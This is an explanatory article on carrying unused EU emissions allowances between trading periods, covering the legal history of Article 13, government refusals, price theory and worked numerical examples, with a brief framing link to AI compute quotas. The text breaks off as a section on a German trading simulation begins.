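# Carrying unused allowances between EU emissions trading periods, and the same question for AI compute quotas

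## How EU allowances work and which could be kept for the next period

The European Union Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) is a market in allowances, which are rights to emit greenhouse gases. It opened in January 2005 with about 11,500 installations, mostly power stations and factories. *An Early Assessment of National Allocation Plans for Phase 2* (Rogge, Schleich and Betz, 2006) attributes nearly 45 per cent of the Union's carbon dioxide emissions to them. The system runs in trading periods, each with its own limit and rules: Phase I (2005–2007), Phase II (2008–2012), Phase III (2013–2020) and Phase IV (2021–2030). Companies could save unused allowances for later years within the same period. Unused Phase I allowances expired in spring 2008, but those from Phase II kept their value, and a large surplus passed into later periods.

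Economists call keeping unused rights for later "banking". A carry-over rule determines whether holders may bank, how much, and at what value. A government that capped the computing power used for artificial intelligence and gave each developer a share would also have to decide whether developers could carry the unused part of their share into the next year. No working market in such shares exists, so most of the evidence has to come from emissions markets. The EU's market is unusual because it tried both allowing and forbidding banking within a few years.

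### One installation through Phase I

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2003/87/EC* (2003), which created the system, defines an allowance as a right to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another listed gas, during a specified period. A cap is the total number of allowances that the authorities issue for a period. In Phases I and II, the cap for the whole Union was the sum of the national totals. Each member state wrote a national allocation plan stating how many allowances it would issue and to whom, and the European Commission, the Union's executive, reviewed the plans. States had to give away at least 95 per cent of their allowances in Phase I and at least 90 per cent in Phase II.

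In an invented example, a government grants a cement works 100,000 allowances a year. Under the 2003 text, the national authority credits the first 100,000 to the works' account by 28 February 2005. The kiln emits 92,000 tonnes that year, and the operator reports the figure. If a verifier has not found the report satisfactory by 31 March 2006, the operator cannot transfer any allowances until one does. By 30 April 2006 the operator surrenders 92,000 allowances to the authority, which cancels them. An operator that surrenders too few pays a fine of 40 euros per missing tonne in Phase I and 100 euros afterwards, and still owes the missing allowances the following year.

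The works now has 8,000 spare allowances. It can sell them, since any person may hold allowances and every member state must accept those issued by another. Even a free allowance therefore has a cost, because whoever uses it gives up the money it would have sold for. The works can instead bank the 8,000. Suppose it does, and the next two years go as follows.

| Year | Allowances received | Tonnes emitted | Unused allowances after surrender, with earlier years' leftovers |
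|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 100,000 | 92,000 | 8,000 |
| 2006 | 100,000 | 105,000 | 3,000 |
| 2007 | 100,000 | 98,000 | 5,000 |

In 2006 the works emits more than its allocation for the year and covers the excess with allowances it has saved. If it had saved none, it could have bought 5,000 allowances or borrowed them, which means using a future allocation to cover present emissions. The directive has no article on borrowing, but the calendar makes it possible. Each year's allowances arrive by the end of February, and operators must surrender allowances for the previous year by the end of April. For two months an operator holds both allocations and can use this year's allowances to cover last year's emissions. Operators could not do this for 2007, the final year of Phase I, because the allowances arriving in February 2008 belonged to Phase II and could not cover 2007 emissions.

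After the surrender of 30 April 2008, 5,000 allowances were still in the account. Everything described so far is banking within a period, which no member state could forbid. Keeping those 5,000 for the next period would be banking between periods, and whether that was allowed depended on one verb in Article 13 of the directive.

### Article 13 in three versions

In 2003 the European Parliament and Council made every allowance valid only for emissions during the period for which a state had issued it. Formally, even Phase II allowances expired at the end of their period, and their value could be carried forward only if the state issued new allowances in exchange. For the move from Phase I to Phase II, Article 13(2) required authorities to cancel leftover allowances four months after the start of 2008 and provided that member states "may issue allowances" for the new period to replace them.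 Article 13(3) required the same cancellation for each later period, but provided that member states "shall issue allowances" as replacements. The cement works therefore had a legal claim to replacements for any allowances left at the end of 2012, while its government could choose whether to replace the 5,000 left over from 2007.

National governments blocked banking between the first two periods, state by state, by declining an option to allow it. The ban is often attributed to the EU, but the directive contains none. *On the assessment of national allocation plans* (2006), a European Commission communication to the other EU institutions, reported that 23 of 25 member states had decided against banking. It also called banking "in principle a sound design element" of an emissions trading scheme, so the Commission had no general objection to it.

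In 2009 the European Parliament and Council replaced Article 13 and removed the optional clause. Allowances issued from 2013 were to be valid for eight-year periods, the first of which matched Phase III. Four months into each period, the authorities would cancel allowances that were no longer valid, and states had to replace them. Since the first cancellation fell in spring 2013, states also had to replace allowances left over from Phase II.

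A later amendment by the European Parliament and Council ended the exchange and made allowances issued from 1 January 2013 onwards valid indefinitely. For a holder, this has much the same effect as a guaranteed one-for-one replacement, without the paperwork. However, allowances issued from 2021 carry a mark showing their ten-year period, and they are valid only for emissions from the first year of that period onwards. The amendment therefore allows unlimited banking across the boundary between periods but still prevents borrowing across it. For example, an allowance from 2019 can cover emissions in 2025, but an allowance from 2021 cannot cover emissions in 2020.

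### Why governments refused

Phase II coincided with the first commitment period of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty under which industrialised countries agreed to limit their emissions for 2008–2012. The EU had promised to cut emissions by 8 per cent from base-year levels, in most cases those of 1990, and had divided the cut among its fifteen older members. Most of the ten newer members had their own targets of 6 or 8 per cent, but Cyprus and Malta had none. Each state with a target received its emission budget for the five years as Assigned Amount Units, each covering one tonne of emissions.

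Phase I fell outside that budget, so a government gained no Kyoto unit when a factory avoided a tonne of emissions in 2006. If the government had agreed to banking, the replacement allowance would have let some factory emit a tonne between 2008 and 2012, which the government would have had to cover from its Kyoto budget.

A simple example shows who would have borne the burden of carrying allowances over. Suppose a state has a Kyoto budget of 500 million tonnes for the five years. Its allocation plan gives 200 million to the installations in the trading system and leaves 300 million for homes, transport, farms and services. Companies end Phase I with 15 million unused allowances. All figures in the table are in millions.

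| What the government does | Ordinary Phase II allowances | Replacement allowances | Budget left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to replace | 200 | 0 | 300 |
| Replaces on top of the plan | 200 | 15 | 285 |
| Replaces within the plan's total | 185 | 15 | 300 |

In the second row, households, drivers and farmers have to cut their emissions by another 5 per cent, or the treasury has to buy 15 million Kyoto units abroad. At 20 euros a tonne, about the highest price of Phase II allowances in the first half of 2007, the units would cost 300 million euros. In the third row, industry bears the cost instead. Every installation's ordinary allocation shrinks by 7.5 per cent, and companies with leftover allowances gain at the expense of companies without them.

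Selling a replacement allowance to a foreign company would not have helped the government that issued it, because the Kyoto unit behind the allowance would have left the country too. Alberola and Chevallier (2007) add in *European Carbon Prices and Banking Restrictions* that a Kyoto rule could limit large transfers, because it required states to keep 90 per cent of their units in reserve. The state in the example could transfer at most 50 million units, and exports of replacement allowances alone might account for almost a third of that.

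Governments also had to decide whether to replace leftover Phase I allowances before they knew how many there would be. The directive required Phase II plans by the end of June 2006, 18 months before the period began, and a final decision on the national total 12 months before it began. The number of leftover allowances would be certain only after the last surrender, at the end of April 2008, but early signs suggested it would be large. The first verified figures, published in April 2006, showed emissions for 2005 about 80 million tonnes below the allowances handed out for that year, as Alberola and Chevallier report, and the Phase I price fell sharply on the news. Three such years would leave roughly 240 million allowances across the Union. Alberola and Chevallier note that carrying over an unexpectedly large number would have forced further cuts on the sectors outside the system.

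Rogge and colleagues examined 18 final or draft plans for Phase II and judged that the older member states had generally given their trading installations too many allowances, which already left households, services and transport to make more of the cuts than they would under the cheapest division. Based on 2004 figures, Italy and Spain were each missing their Kyoto targets by nearly 100 million tonnes a year, and Germany by 43 million. Spain planned to buy credits from abroad for 57 million tonnes a year. Each replacement allowance would have increased the shortfall that a government in that position was already paying to reduce.

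The Kyoto motive explains some refusals less well than others. On the same figures, France, Greece, Sweden and the United Kingdom had already reached their targets, and the newer members were well below theirs. Replacing some leftover allowances would have used up Kyoto units that these governments could otherwise sell, but it would not have put them in breach. Most of them still refused. France and Poland, the two that at first meant to allow banking, were both in this group, and Poland had the largest margin, about 147 million tonnes a year. A margin under the Kyoto target seems to have been necessary for a government to consider banking, but it was clearly not enough to make one permit it.

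### The French and Polish plans

Under recital 9 of the directive's preamble, a state could limit replacements to cancelled allowances that matched emission reductions the holder had made on that state's territory between 2005 and 2007. If 3,000 of the cement works' 5,000 unused allowances came from a more efficient kiln and the other 2,000 from a generous allocation, its government could replace the 3,000 and let the rest lapse. That would reward the works for reducing emissions but not for errors in the first allocation. However, someone would have to work out what the works would have emitted with the old kiln, which a trading system doesn't otherwise require because it counts only actual emissions.

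According to Alberola and Chevallier, every member state except France and Poland had ruled out transfers into Phase II when trading began in 2005. In its communication of November 2006, the European Commission raised two difficulties with such transfers. The first was EU State aid law, which restricts subsidies to companies. A government that issued free replacement allowances would be giving away something it could have sold as Assigned Amount Units. The Commission therefore wanted notice of any such scheme, and warned that it would probably find the aid unlawful unless the companies could show real emission reductions in Phase I. This warning made the optional limit in recital 9 nearly a requirement.

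The Commission also objected that issuing replacements on top of a state's permitted total would break the cap. The directive required states to set their totals in line with the potential of the installations to reduce emissions, and the Commission had used this criterion to calculate how many allowances each state could justify. In its view, a state could bank allowances only if it subtracted them from that number, as in the third row of the table above.

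The Commission decided on both countries' plans on 26 March 2007. *Republic of Poland v Commission of the European Communities* (2009), the Court of First Instance's judgment on Poland's later challenge, reproduces the operative part of the Polish decision, C(2007) 1295, in full. Poland had asked for an average of 284.6 million allowances a year. The Commission cut this by 76.1 million, to a ceiling of 208.5 million. Poland then had to deduct from the ceiling one fifth of all the allowances it "decides to issue pursuant to Article 13(2)", the optional clause.

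The fraction is one fifth because the ceiling was annual and the period lasted five years. If Poland had replaced 10 million leftover allowances, its ceiling would have fallen by 2 million a year. Over the period it could then have issued 1,032.6 million ordinary allowances and 10 million replacements, for a total of 1,042.6 million, the same as without banking.

France first proposed 155.6 million allowances a year, withdrew that plan in November 2006 and then proposed 132.8 million. The European Commission (2007) accepted the new figure in full and asked for one technical change. The French government's *Décret n° 2007-979* (2007), which put the plan into effect, cites the decision as C(2007) 1351.

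The Commission's decision of 26 March set out how Poland should subtract replacement allowances, which implies that Poland could still issue them. But the Commission had removed most of the reason to do so. Any allowance for a company with leftovers now had to come out of another Polish company's allocation, in a plan that had just lost more than a quarter of its volume. Alberola and Chevallier write that both governments gave up the transfer during these negotiations and that the decision validated the ban, but the claim about the ban is too strong in Poland's case.

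No court ruled on whether the Commission could insist on the deduction. One of Poland's nine pleas invoked Article 13(2), but in September 2009 the Court of First Instance annulled the entire decision on other grounds and did not examine the remaining pleas. It found that the Commission had replaced Poland's data with its own and had fixed a ceiling, although the directive left the choice of the total to the member states. The outcome could hardly have mattered for banking, because the date for cancelling Phase I allowances had passed more than a year earlier. The plan Poland submitted in April 2010 kept the total at 208.5 million allowances a year, according to EUbusiness, a news service on EU affairs.

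### Whether refusal was a prisoner's dilemma

Before the system opened, the German economists Schleich, Ehrhart and colleagues (2004) predicted that governments would ban carrying unused allowances into the next period, and called the likely ban a mistake. Their paper, *Banning banking in EU emissions trading*, reported a simulation of the ban. It also used game theory to argue that, under reasonable assumptions, an EU-wide ban would be the equilibrium, meaning that no single state could do better by departing from it. They saw a possible prisoner's dilemma, in which each state gains by banning carryover whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if they had agreed to allow it. They recommended that member states coordinate their decisions.

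Such a dilemma seems possible under the directive, which let anybody hold allowances and transfer them freely across borders. If only one state replaced unused Phase I allowances, holders everywhere else would sell theirs to buyers in that state instead of letting them expire, and its government would have to cover the whole Union's surplus from its own Kyoto budget.

In an invented example, companies in each of two states, A and B, hold 10 million leftover allowances. Each replacement allowance is worth 1 euro to its holder and costs the issuing government 1 euro, the price of the Kyoto unit the government gives up. Banking also lets companies spread their reductions more cheaply over time. If all 20 million allowances carry over, this saves 4 million euros, half of it in each state.

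If both countries allow banking, each government spends 10 million euros, and its companies gain 10 million and save another 2 million. If only A allows it, B's companies sell their leftover allowances in A, and competition among buyers pushes the price close to 1 euro. A's government then spends 20 million, while A's companies gain 10 million and save 2 million. B's companies collect 10 million from their sales and save 2 million, and B's government pays nothing. The table gives each country's total in millions of euros.

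| | B allows banking | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A allows banking | A +2, B +2 | A −8, B +12 |
| A refuses | A +12, B −8 | A 0, B 0 |

A does better by refusing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore refuse and get nothing, although each could have received 2 million.

This result depends on the example's assumptions, mainly that leftover allowances flow in from abroad. Recital 9 gave governments a way to stop that flow, since an allowance bought from a company abroad does not match a reduction at home. With that limit in place, a state that is alone in allowing banking replaces only its own 10 million allowances. Its government's loss and its companies' gain cancel out, half the allowances produce half the saving, and each state ends 1 million ahead. Allowing banking is then the better choice whatever the other state does, so the dilemma disappears. The example leaves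 out the work of proving reductions, which may well have put governments off.

The table also gives equal weight to a euro lost to the treasury and a euro gained by a cement company. A government that was short of its Kyoto target, and would have to recover the difference from drivers and households, had reason to give the company's euro less weight. If it counts each euro of company gains as 70 cents, mutual banking yields 8.4 minus 10, a loss of 1.6 million for each state. Refusal is still the equilibrium, but both governments now prefer it to mutual banking, so coordination would not help them. Spain and Italy look more like this case than like the first.

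The saving from banking is real if the leftover allowances represent reductions that companies made early because early reductions were cheap. Leftovers from over-generous allocation cost nothing to produce, and replacing them with new allowances on top of those in the Phase II plans would have raised emissions in 2008–2012, a harm the table does not show. Alberola and Chevallier suggest that governments may have given up flexibility in Phase I to keep its design errors out of Phase II. If so, the ban protected Phase II, and a joint decision to allow unlimited banking would have been a mistake.

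The refusal of 23 states fits the prediction by Schleich and colleagues, but it fits the plain Kyoto motive just as well, so the count isn't evidence for one over the other. The drafting of Article 13 is slightly better evidence. Member states' governments sit in the Council, which adopted the directive together with the Parliament, so they were able to coordinate as the economists had asked. They did so for every transition between periods after the first, by binding themselves to replace unused allowances. Governments that feared a dilemma at the end of 2007 could have written "shall" for that transition too. They wrote "may", which suggests that most of them wanted to be free to refuse.

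## What economic theory predicts under expiry and under banking

During a trading period, a company compares the price of an allowance with the cost of emitting one tonne less (its marginal abatement cost). If allowances sell at 20 euros, a company that can avoid a tonne for 12 euros does so and sells the spare allowance, while a company that would have to spend 30 euros buys an allowance instead. Companies trade until the last tonne each one avoids costs about as much as an allowance. Carry-over rules affect this price because what companies will pay for an allowance now depends on what they expect a leftover one to be worth at the end of the period.

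### The price at expiry

Suppose unused allowances expire and the last day has arrived. The emissions have already happened, so no company can reduce them. If companies together hold more allowances than they need, some will go unused. Holders of these spare allowances would accept any price above zero, so competition among them drives the price to zero. The cement works was in this position in spring 2008 with its 5,000 leftover allowances.

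If companies together hold too few allowances to cover their emissions, at least one of them would owe a 40-euro fine and a Phase II allowance for each allowance it lacks at the end of Phase I. It would therefore pay up to the sum of the two for a Phase I allowance. With Phase II allowances at 18 euros, the price in a short market ends at 58 euros. The size of the shortage or surplus doesn't affect the final price, which is zero whether the surplus is one million allowances or 200 million.

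*Pricing emission permits in the absence of abatement* models a Phase I allowance as a binary option, a contract that pays a fixed sum if a stated event occurs and nothing otherwise. Here the event is that total emissions exceed the cap. Before the last day, the allowance price equals the payoff in a shortage multiplied by the probability of a shortage. Abatement costs do not affect the price because the model assumes that companies cannot change their emissions in the time left and hold allowances only as protection against the fine.

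That assumption is extreme, but Phase I came fairly close to it. Companies had little more than a year between the first legislation and the start of trading, and planning and installing new equipment often takes longer than the three-year period. Power companies could in principle burn gas instead of coal, but long-term fuel contracts typically limited how far they could switch.

Invented figures can illustrate how such a price behaves. Companies hold 500 million allowances for the rest of the period. Traders expect emissions of 490 million tonnes, with a standard deviation of 20 million, and a shortage would cost 58 euros a tonne. If emissions follow a normal distribution, the probability of a shortage is 31 per cent and the price is about 18 euros. If a report lowers expected emissions to 470 million tonnes, the price drops to about 4 euros. The price can also collapse while the expected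 surplus stays at 10 million. If the standard deviation shrinks to 5 million as the period nears its end, the probability of a shortage falls to 2.3 per cent and the price to 1.30 euros.

### The Ellerman–Parsons ratio

The same formula can be turned round to estimate the probability of a shortage from market prices. Ellerman and Parsons proposed this in 2006, and Alberola and Chevallier give their ratio as:

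probability of shortage = P(Dec 2007) / (40 + P(Dec 2008))

P(Dec 2007) is the futures price of a Phase I allowance, meaning the price agreed now for delivery in December 2007, shortly before the allowance expires. P(Dec 2008) is the futures price of a Phase II allowance for delivery a year later, and 40 is the fine in euros. So the bottom of the fraction is the cost of being one allowance short, and the top is what traders will pay now to avoid that cost.

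If the two futures prices are 12 and 18 euros, the ratio is 12/58, or 21 per cent. If they are 0.20 and 20 euros, it is 0.20/60, or 0.3 per cent. Since a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent, the formula also caps the Phase I price at 58 euros in the first case and 60 in the second.

The ratio is the probability of a shortage only if the price must end at either zero or the full cost of a shortage. Early in a period, a price of 12 euros may mean that the last tonne companies need to avoid will cost them 12 euros, in which case 21 per cent is a poor guide to the risk of a shortage. The ratio becomes more reliable close to expiry, when companies have run out of ways to adjust.

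The calculation also assumes that traders are indifferent to risk. If companies pay extra to be safe from the fine, the ratio overstates the likelihood of a shortage. Even if they don't, the ratio is probably slightly too high, because a shortage would force companies to replace the missing allowances with Phase II ones, which would push the Phase II price above the futures price.

### Substitutes for banking

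The price divides less sharply between zero and the penalty if companies can still adjust their emissions near the end of the period. Ellerman (2005), in *EU ETS Allowance Pricing in the Absence of (Explicit) Banking*, compared how far companies could adjust their emissions with how far weather, fuel prices and economic activity could shift those emissions by chance. If companies can adjust by at least as much, they can close any gap between emissions and allowances, and the price moves smoothly towards a single value. Otherwise, the price ends at either zero or the penalty. Ellerman thought it would start at about 20 euros in that case.

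Ellerman considered an all-or-nothing ending unlikely, because he expected companies to find substitutes for banking. Credits from emission-reduction projects in developing countries could be used in either period, so a company that had planned to surrender them for 2007 could surrender cheap Phase I allowances instead and save the credits for Phase II. A factory could also produce more in late 2007, store the goods, and produce less in early 2008. Both methods use up spare Phase I allowances and reduce the need for Phase II allowances. He therefore expected the 2007 price to approach the expected 2008 price.

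The leftover allowances nevertheless expired worthless, so the substitutes must have been too small. A company can save only the credits it would otherwise have surrendered, and a factory can shift only as much production as it can store. As late as October 2007, Alberola and Chevallier wrote that the registry link needed to deliver project credits to European accounts was due by the end of the year. Ellerman had called the size of the credit stock the critical issue.

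### The price when companies can bank

If unused allowances stay valid, their holders can compare selling now with selling later. Suppose traders expect a price of 22 euros next year and require a return of 10 per cent for waiting. They will pay up to 20 euros today. If the price fell to 18, they could buy allowances, keep them for a year and expect to earn 22 per cent, so their purchases would push the price back up to 20. In general:

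today's price ≥ expected price next year / (1 + required return)

The required return is the safe interest rate plus a risk premium. Under expiry, the price floor disappears at the end of the period because the allowance will be worthless the next year.

While somebody holds a bank of unused allowances, today's price equals the expected future price discounted at the return holders require. Suppose holders expect a price of 21 euros next year and require a 5 per cent return. If today's price were also 21 euros, they would earn nothing by waiting, so they would sell until the price fell to 20. The price therefore rises at the required return for as long as holders keep a bank. Economists call this Hotelling's rule, after Harold Hotelling's 1931 analysis of mines, whose owners face the same choice between selling ore now and leaving it in the ground.

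Rubin (1996), in *A Model of Intertemporal Emission Trading, Banking, and Borrowing*, applied this reasoning to emissions. *Prices versus quantities versus bankable quantities* (Fell, MacKenzie and Pizer, 2012) summarises his finding that companies trading with each other and across time choose the same path of emissions as a planner who minimises their total costs. The result holds in a market without uncertainty, and the planner counts only the cost of reducing emissions, not the harm they cause.

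Schennach (1998), in *The Economics of Pollution Permit Banking in the Context of Title IV*, modelled the American Acid Rain Program, which limited sulphur dioxide from power stations and let operators save allowances but not borrow them from future years. The program covered the 263 dirtiest generating units from 1995 to 1999, and was to cover more than 2,000 under a stricter limit from 2000. Operators knew their future allocations. Without banking, the cost of avoiding a tonne of emissions would have jumped in 2000. With banking, operators save allowances beforehand until they no longer expect a jump.

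In her model, companies save allowances only if their marginal cost would otherwise rise faster than the required return. This happens when they know the cap will be cut, but not when the cap and demand are constant. The bank eventually runs out after the cut, because the cost of waiting grows every year and the benefit of the saved allowances does not keep up. From then on, the price rises more slowly than the required return. The model's results depend on the total number of extra allowances in the generous early phase, not on when in that phase they are allocated.

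### Gains from timing and gains from a looser cap

A market with two periods shows what banking saves. Companies would emit 100 tonnes in each period if allowances were free. The cap is 105 tonnes in the first period and 85 in the second. The marginal cost of avoiding emissions, in euros per tonne, is twice the number of tonnes avoided, and the total cost in euros is the square of the number of tonnes avoided. Avoiding 10 tonnes therefore brings the marginal cost to 20 euros and the total cost to 100 euros. Allowance holders require no return for waiting.

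| Rule | Price in period 1 (euros) | Price in period 2 (euros) | Total cost (euros) | Total emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused allowances expire | 0 | 30 | 225 | 185 |
| Companies may bank | 10 | 10 | 50 | 190 |
| Companies may bank, second cap cut to 80 | 15 | 15 | 112.5 | 185 |

Under expiry, companies emit 100 tonnes in the first period and lose 5 spare allowances. They then have to avoid 15 tonnes in the second period.

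Under banking, they have 190 allowances for the two periods together and need to avoid only 10 tonnes. The cheapest way is to avoid 5 in each period. They emit 95 tonnes in the first period, save 10 allowances and use them in the second.

The cost falls by 175 euros, but part of the saving comes from emitting 5 more tonnes. The last row removes that part by cutting the second cap to 80, which keeps total emissions at 185 tonnes. Companies then avoid 7.5 tonnes in each period, at a total cost of 112.50 euros. Better timing alone therefore saves 112.50 euros, and the looser total cap saves the remaining 62.50.

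The 5 extra tonnes save companies 12.50 euros per tonne. If a tonne does more than 12.50 euros of harm, society gains by cutting the second cap. Banking without the cut saves 175 euros compared with expiry and adds 5 tonnes of emissions, so it is still better than expiry unless a tonne does more than 35 euros of harm. A government that cannot cut the second cap may therefore still have good reason to allow banking.

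Cutting the cap to 80 removes only the 5 allowances that companies could save without reducing emissions. The European Commission went further with Poland, requiring that every carried-over allowance be subtracted from the later total. Under that rule, companies in the example could use exactly 85 allowances in the second period no matter how many they had saved, and the price would be 30 euros.

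If companies knew of this condition from the start, each would still save allowances, because its own would keep their value while all companies shared the deduction. They would save until the first-period price also reached 30. Total cost would rise to 450 euros and emissions would fall to 170 tonnes. If the government announced the condition only after the first period's emissions had occurred, total cost and emissions would be the same as under expiry.

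The example also shows how banking carries an allocation error into later periods. Suppose the first cap is 115 instead of 105. Under expiry, the second-period price is still 30 euros. Under banking, companies have 200 allowances for 200 tonnes, so the price is zero in both periods and nobody reduces emissions. The error in the first cap therefore cancels the whole reduction the government planned for the second period.

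Comparing total emissions is enough if it matters little when a tonne is emitted, but otherwise a one-for-one exchange between periods may be wrong. Leiby and Rubin (2001), in *Intertemporal permit trading for the control of greenhouse gas emissions*, show that a regulator can reach the best outcome for society by setting the right total cap and the right exchange ratio for banking and borrowing. They derive the ratio for greenhouse gases from how the damage from accumulated emissions changes over time. With a one-for-one exchange, prices rise at the interest rate while companies bank, but the damage may not grow at that rate.

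### Price spikes when the bank is empty

Banking helps against unexpected scarcity only if someone has already saved allowances. This example uses the same cost curve, but the cap is 90 tonnes in each of two years. A cold winter in the first year may raise uncontrolled emissions from 100 to 108 tonnes, or a mild one may lower them to 92. Companies learn whether the winter is cold or mild before they decide how much to reduce emissions. The table gives the first-year price in euros.

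| First winter | No allowances saved earlier | 10 allowances saved earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20 | 10 |
| Cold | 36 | 18 |
| Mild | 12 | 2 |

When companies have banked 10 allowances, they spread the effect of an unexpectedly cold or mild winter over both years. The cold winter raises the price by 8 euros, and the mild one lowers it by 8.

Without a bank of saved allowances, companies can still save some after a mild winter, and the price again falls by 8 euros. After a cold winter, the law forbids them to use next year's allowances, so they have to avoid all 8 extra tonnes at once, and the price rises by 16 euros. Schennach points out that once the bank may run out, a rise in demand moves the price more than an equal fall does.

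The risk of a price spike also gives people a reason to keep allowances. In Schennach's model, they may hold a bank even when the expected price several years ahead would give them less than the required return, because they could sell at a high price if the bank ran out before then.

Allowing companies to borrow would remove the asymmetry in the example. But Alberola and Chevallier warn that unrestricted borrowing could lead companies to delay reductions, concentrating emissions in the early years. Companies might also end a period owing so many allowances that carrying the debt into the next would not be sensible.

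### Banked allowances compared with a tax

A tax on emissions fixes the price and lets the quantity vary, whereas a yearly cap without banking does the opposite. Martin Weitzman compared the two in 1974, and Fell and colleagues restate his result for a single period:

advantage of the tax = σ²/(2c²) × (c − b)

Here σ² is the variance of unexpected changes in marginal cost. The slope c measures how fast the marginal cost rises with each tonne avoided, and b measures how fast the benefit of avoiding another tonne falls. The tax is better than the cap if c is larger than b. With σ = 8, c = 2 and b = 0.5, its advantage is 12 euros. If b is 3, the cap is better by 8 euros, because the extra emissions the tax allows in an expensive year would do too much harm.

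For carbon dioxide, b is close to zero because the damage depends on the stock of gas in the atmosphere, which one year's emissions hardly change. A tax therefore comes close to the best possible policy. Fell and colleagues asked how much of the tax's advantage a cap could achieve if companies could bank allowances.

In theory, a bank of unused allowances spreads a cost shock over all the years until the bank runs out. If the bank will last for s more years after the present one, the price changes by only 1/(1 + s) of the shock. For example, if s is 5, a shock of 12 euros moves the price by 2 euros. This fraction applies if shocks do not persist, future costs are not discounted and the slope c is constant. If a shock is permanent, spreading it does not help, because next year will be just as expensive.

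To quantify this, they simulated a climate bill that the US House of Representatives passed in 2009. In their main case, the cap starts at 6 billion tonnes and falls by 3.4 per cent a year, companies can borrow up to one year's allowances, and four fifths of each cost shock persists into the following year. They ran 10,000 simulations. The table gives the gain over fixed yearly limits in the first 20 years, in billions of 2005 dollars.

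| Assumption changed from the main case | Gain from a tax | Gain from bankable allowances | Share of the tax's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 17 | 83% |
| Constant cap with the same total | 21 | 2.6 | 12% |
| Higher discount rate | 17 | 12 | 71% |
| Borrowing of up to four years' allowances | 21 | 19 | 93% |
| Shocks do not persist | 8.6 | 8.4 | 97% |

These gains come only from handling unexpected costs. Fell and colleagues set the fixed limits equal to the average emissions that banking would produce, so the ordinary gain from better timing, such as the 112.50 euros in the two-period example, is additional.

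The constant cap makes the largest difference. With a falling cap, companies save allowances early for the tighter years, and those savings also help when they have bad luck. A constant cap is so strict at the start that companies would rather borrow than save. They therefore almost never have a reason to bank allowances, and the right to do so yields only an eighth of the tax's gain.

The advantage of banking also shrinks over time. Bankable allowances achieve 96 per cent of the tax's gain over the first ten years, but only 58 per cent over forty years. In the simulations, the banked allowances may start to run out around 2030, and prices become more volatile well before that because fewer years remain to spread a shock over.

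### Expected changes to the rules

The price of a bankable allowance depends on every future cap during the life of the bank, including caps that a government may still change. Fell and colleagues did not examine how the prospect of policy changes would affect banking. In Schennach's model, the price moves as soon as news about the future becomes public. If a government announces strict rules against coal for a later year, power stations will need fewer sulphur allowances then, so they save fewer now. The price falls and emissions rise before the rules take effect.

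In the two-period example, suppose companies learn in the first period that the government may cut the second cap from 85 to 80, and they think there is a 50% chance it will. With banking, the price rises immediately from 10 to 12.50 euros. In the second period, it rises to 17.50 if the government makes the cut and falls to 7.50 if it doesn't. In either case, the total cost is about 3 euros higher than if companies had known from the start what the government would do.

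Under expiry, the same news leaves the first-period price at zero. If the cut comes, companies have to avoid 20 tonnes in the second period, the price reaches 40 euros, and the cost is 400 euros, compared with about 116 euros under banking. The early price movement under banking is useful here because companies begin to prepare before the law changes. A tax would stay at its old level until the government changed it.

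How useful such movements are depends on why companies expect a change. If a government adjusts caps as it learns more about the harm from emissions, companies' expectations bring that knowledge into today's price. If companies expect a change because of a political dispute that ends without one, they reduce emissions by the wrong amount in the meantime. Expiry stops disputes about the next period from affecting the current one, but it also keeps useful information out of the price.

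Doubts about whether the government will keep the carry-over rule weaken the price floor. If traders expect a price of 22 euros next year but see a one-in-five chance that the government will cancel saved allowances without compensation, a saved allowance is worth 17.60 euros to them on average. If they require a 10 per cent return, they will pay no more than 16 euros for it today.

### Short planning horizons

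According to the International Carbon Action Partnership (ICAP), emissions trading reaches a target at the lowest cost if decision-makers are rational, have perfect foresight and complete information about prices and costs, and can bank and borrow allowances without limit. Companies that plan only a few years ahead lack that foresight, so they may ignore a tight cap in the distant future even if the law lets them save allowances for it.

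Suppose three periods have caps of 100, 100 and 70 tonnes, uncontrolled emissions of 100 tonnes each, and the same cost curve as before. If companies can bank allowances and plan across all three periods, they cut emissions by 10 tonnes in each, at a constant price of 20 euros and a total cost of 300 euros. If they look only at the current period and the next, they see no scarcity in the first period, so the price is zero and they bank nothing. In the second period they see the lower cap coming, and the price is 30 euros in both remaining periods, for a total cost of 450 euros. If allowances expired after each period, the prices would be 0, 0 and 60 euros and the total cost 900 euros. Short-sighted banking therefore achieves part of the cost saving, but leaves the first-period price as low as under expiry.

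Quemin and Trotignon (2019) modelled companies with a rolling horizon, which plan a fixed number of years ahead and move that window forward each year. Fitted to the EU market for 2008–2017, the model could jointly explain the size of the bank and the returns implied by futures prices. The later version, *Emissions trading with rolling horizons*, extends the data to 2018 and reports that the model also reproduces prices well compared with a standard model in which companies look ahead forever. However, the data cover only eleven years, and an adjustable horizon gives the model more freedom to fit them. The result is good reason to doubt that companies have unlimited foresight, but weaker evidence of how far ahead they look.

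If companies don't plan far ahead, the timing of allowance removals matters as well as the number removed. Quemin (2020), in *Using Supply-Side Policies to Raise Ambition*, reaches this conclusion for the EU's market stability reserve, which holds back allowances from auction when the stock of unused allowances is large. With limited foresight, tightening the emissions limit through the reserve has different effects from tightening it directly.

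In the three-period example, suppose the government wants to remove 15 allowances. If companies look at all three periods, the price is 30 euros in every period whether the government takes the allowances from the first cap or the last. If companies look only one period ahead, taking them from the first cap still gives a price of 30 euros in every period, at a total cost of 675 euros. Taking them from the last cap gives a price of zero in the first period and 45 euros in the other two, at a total cost of about 1,013 euros for the same total emissions.

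## Simulation games and laboratory markets

The models above assume that companies understand the rules and minimise their costs. Researchers have tested these assumptions with simulation games, in which company staff trade using data from their own plants, and with laboratory markets, in which students trade for money. In a laboratory market, the researchers assign each participant's costs, so they can calculate the cheapest possible outcome in advance. They can also change the carry-over rule while keeping everything else the same.

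### The German trading game

In early 2002, before the EU had adopted its emissions trading directive, a group of companies in south-west Germany began a simulation game of emissions trading. The environment ministry of Baden-Württemberg commissioned the project. Schleich, Betz and colleagues (2003), in *Simulating emissions trading in southwest Germany*, report that 15 companies took part, including producers of electricity, cement, glass, steel and paper. *Know-how deficiencies in emissions trading*, a CORDIS account of the game at the Fraunhofer research institute in Karlsruhe, gives the number as 12.

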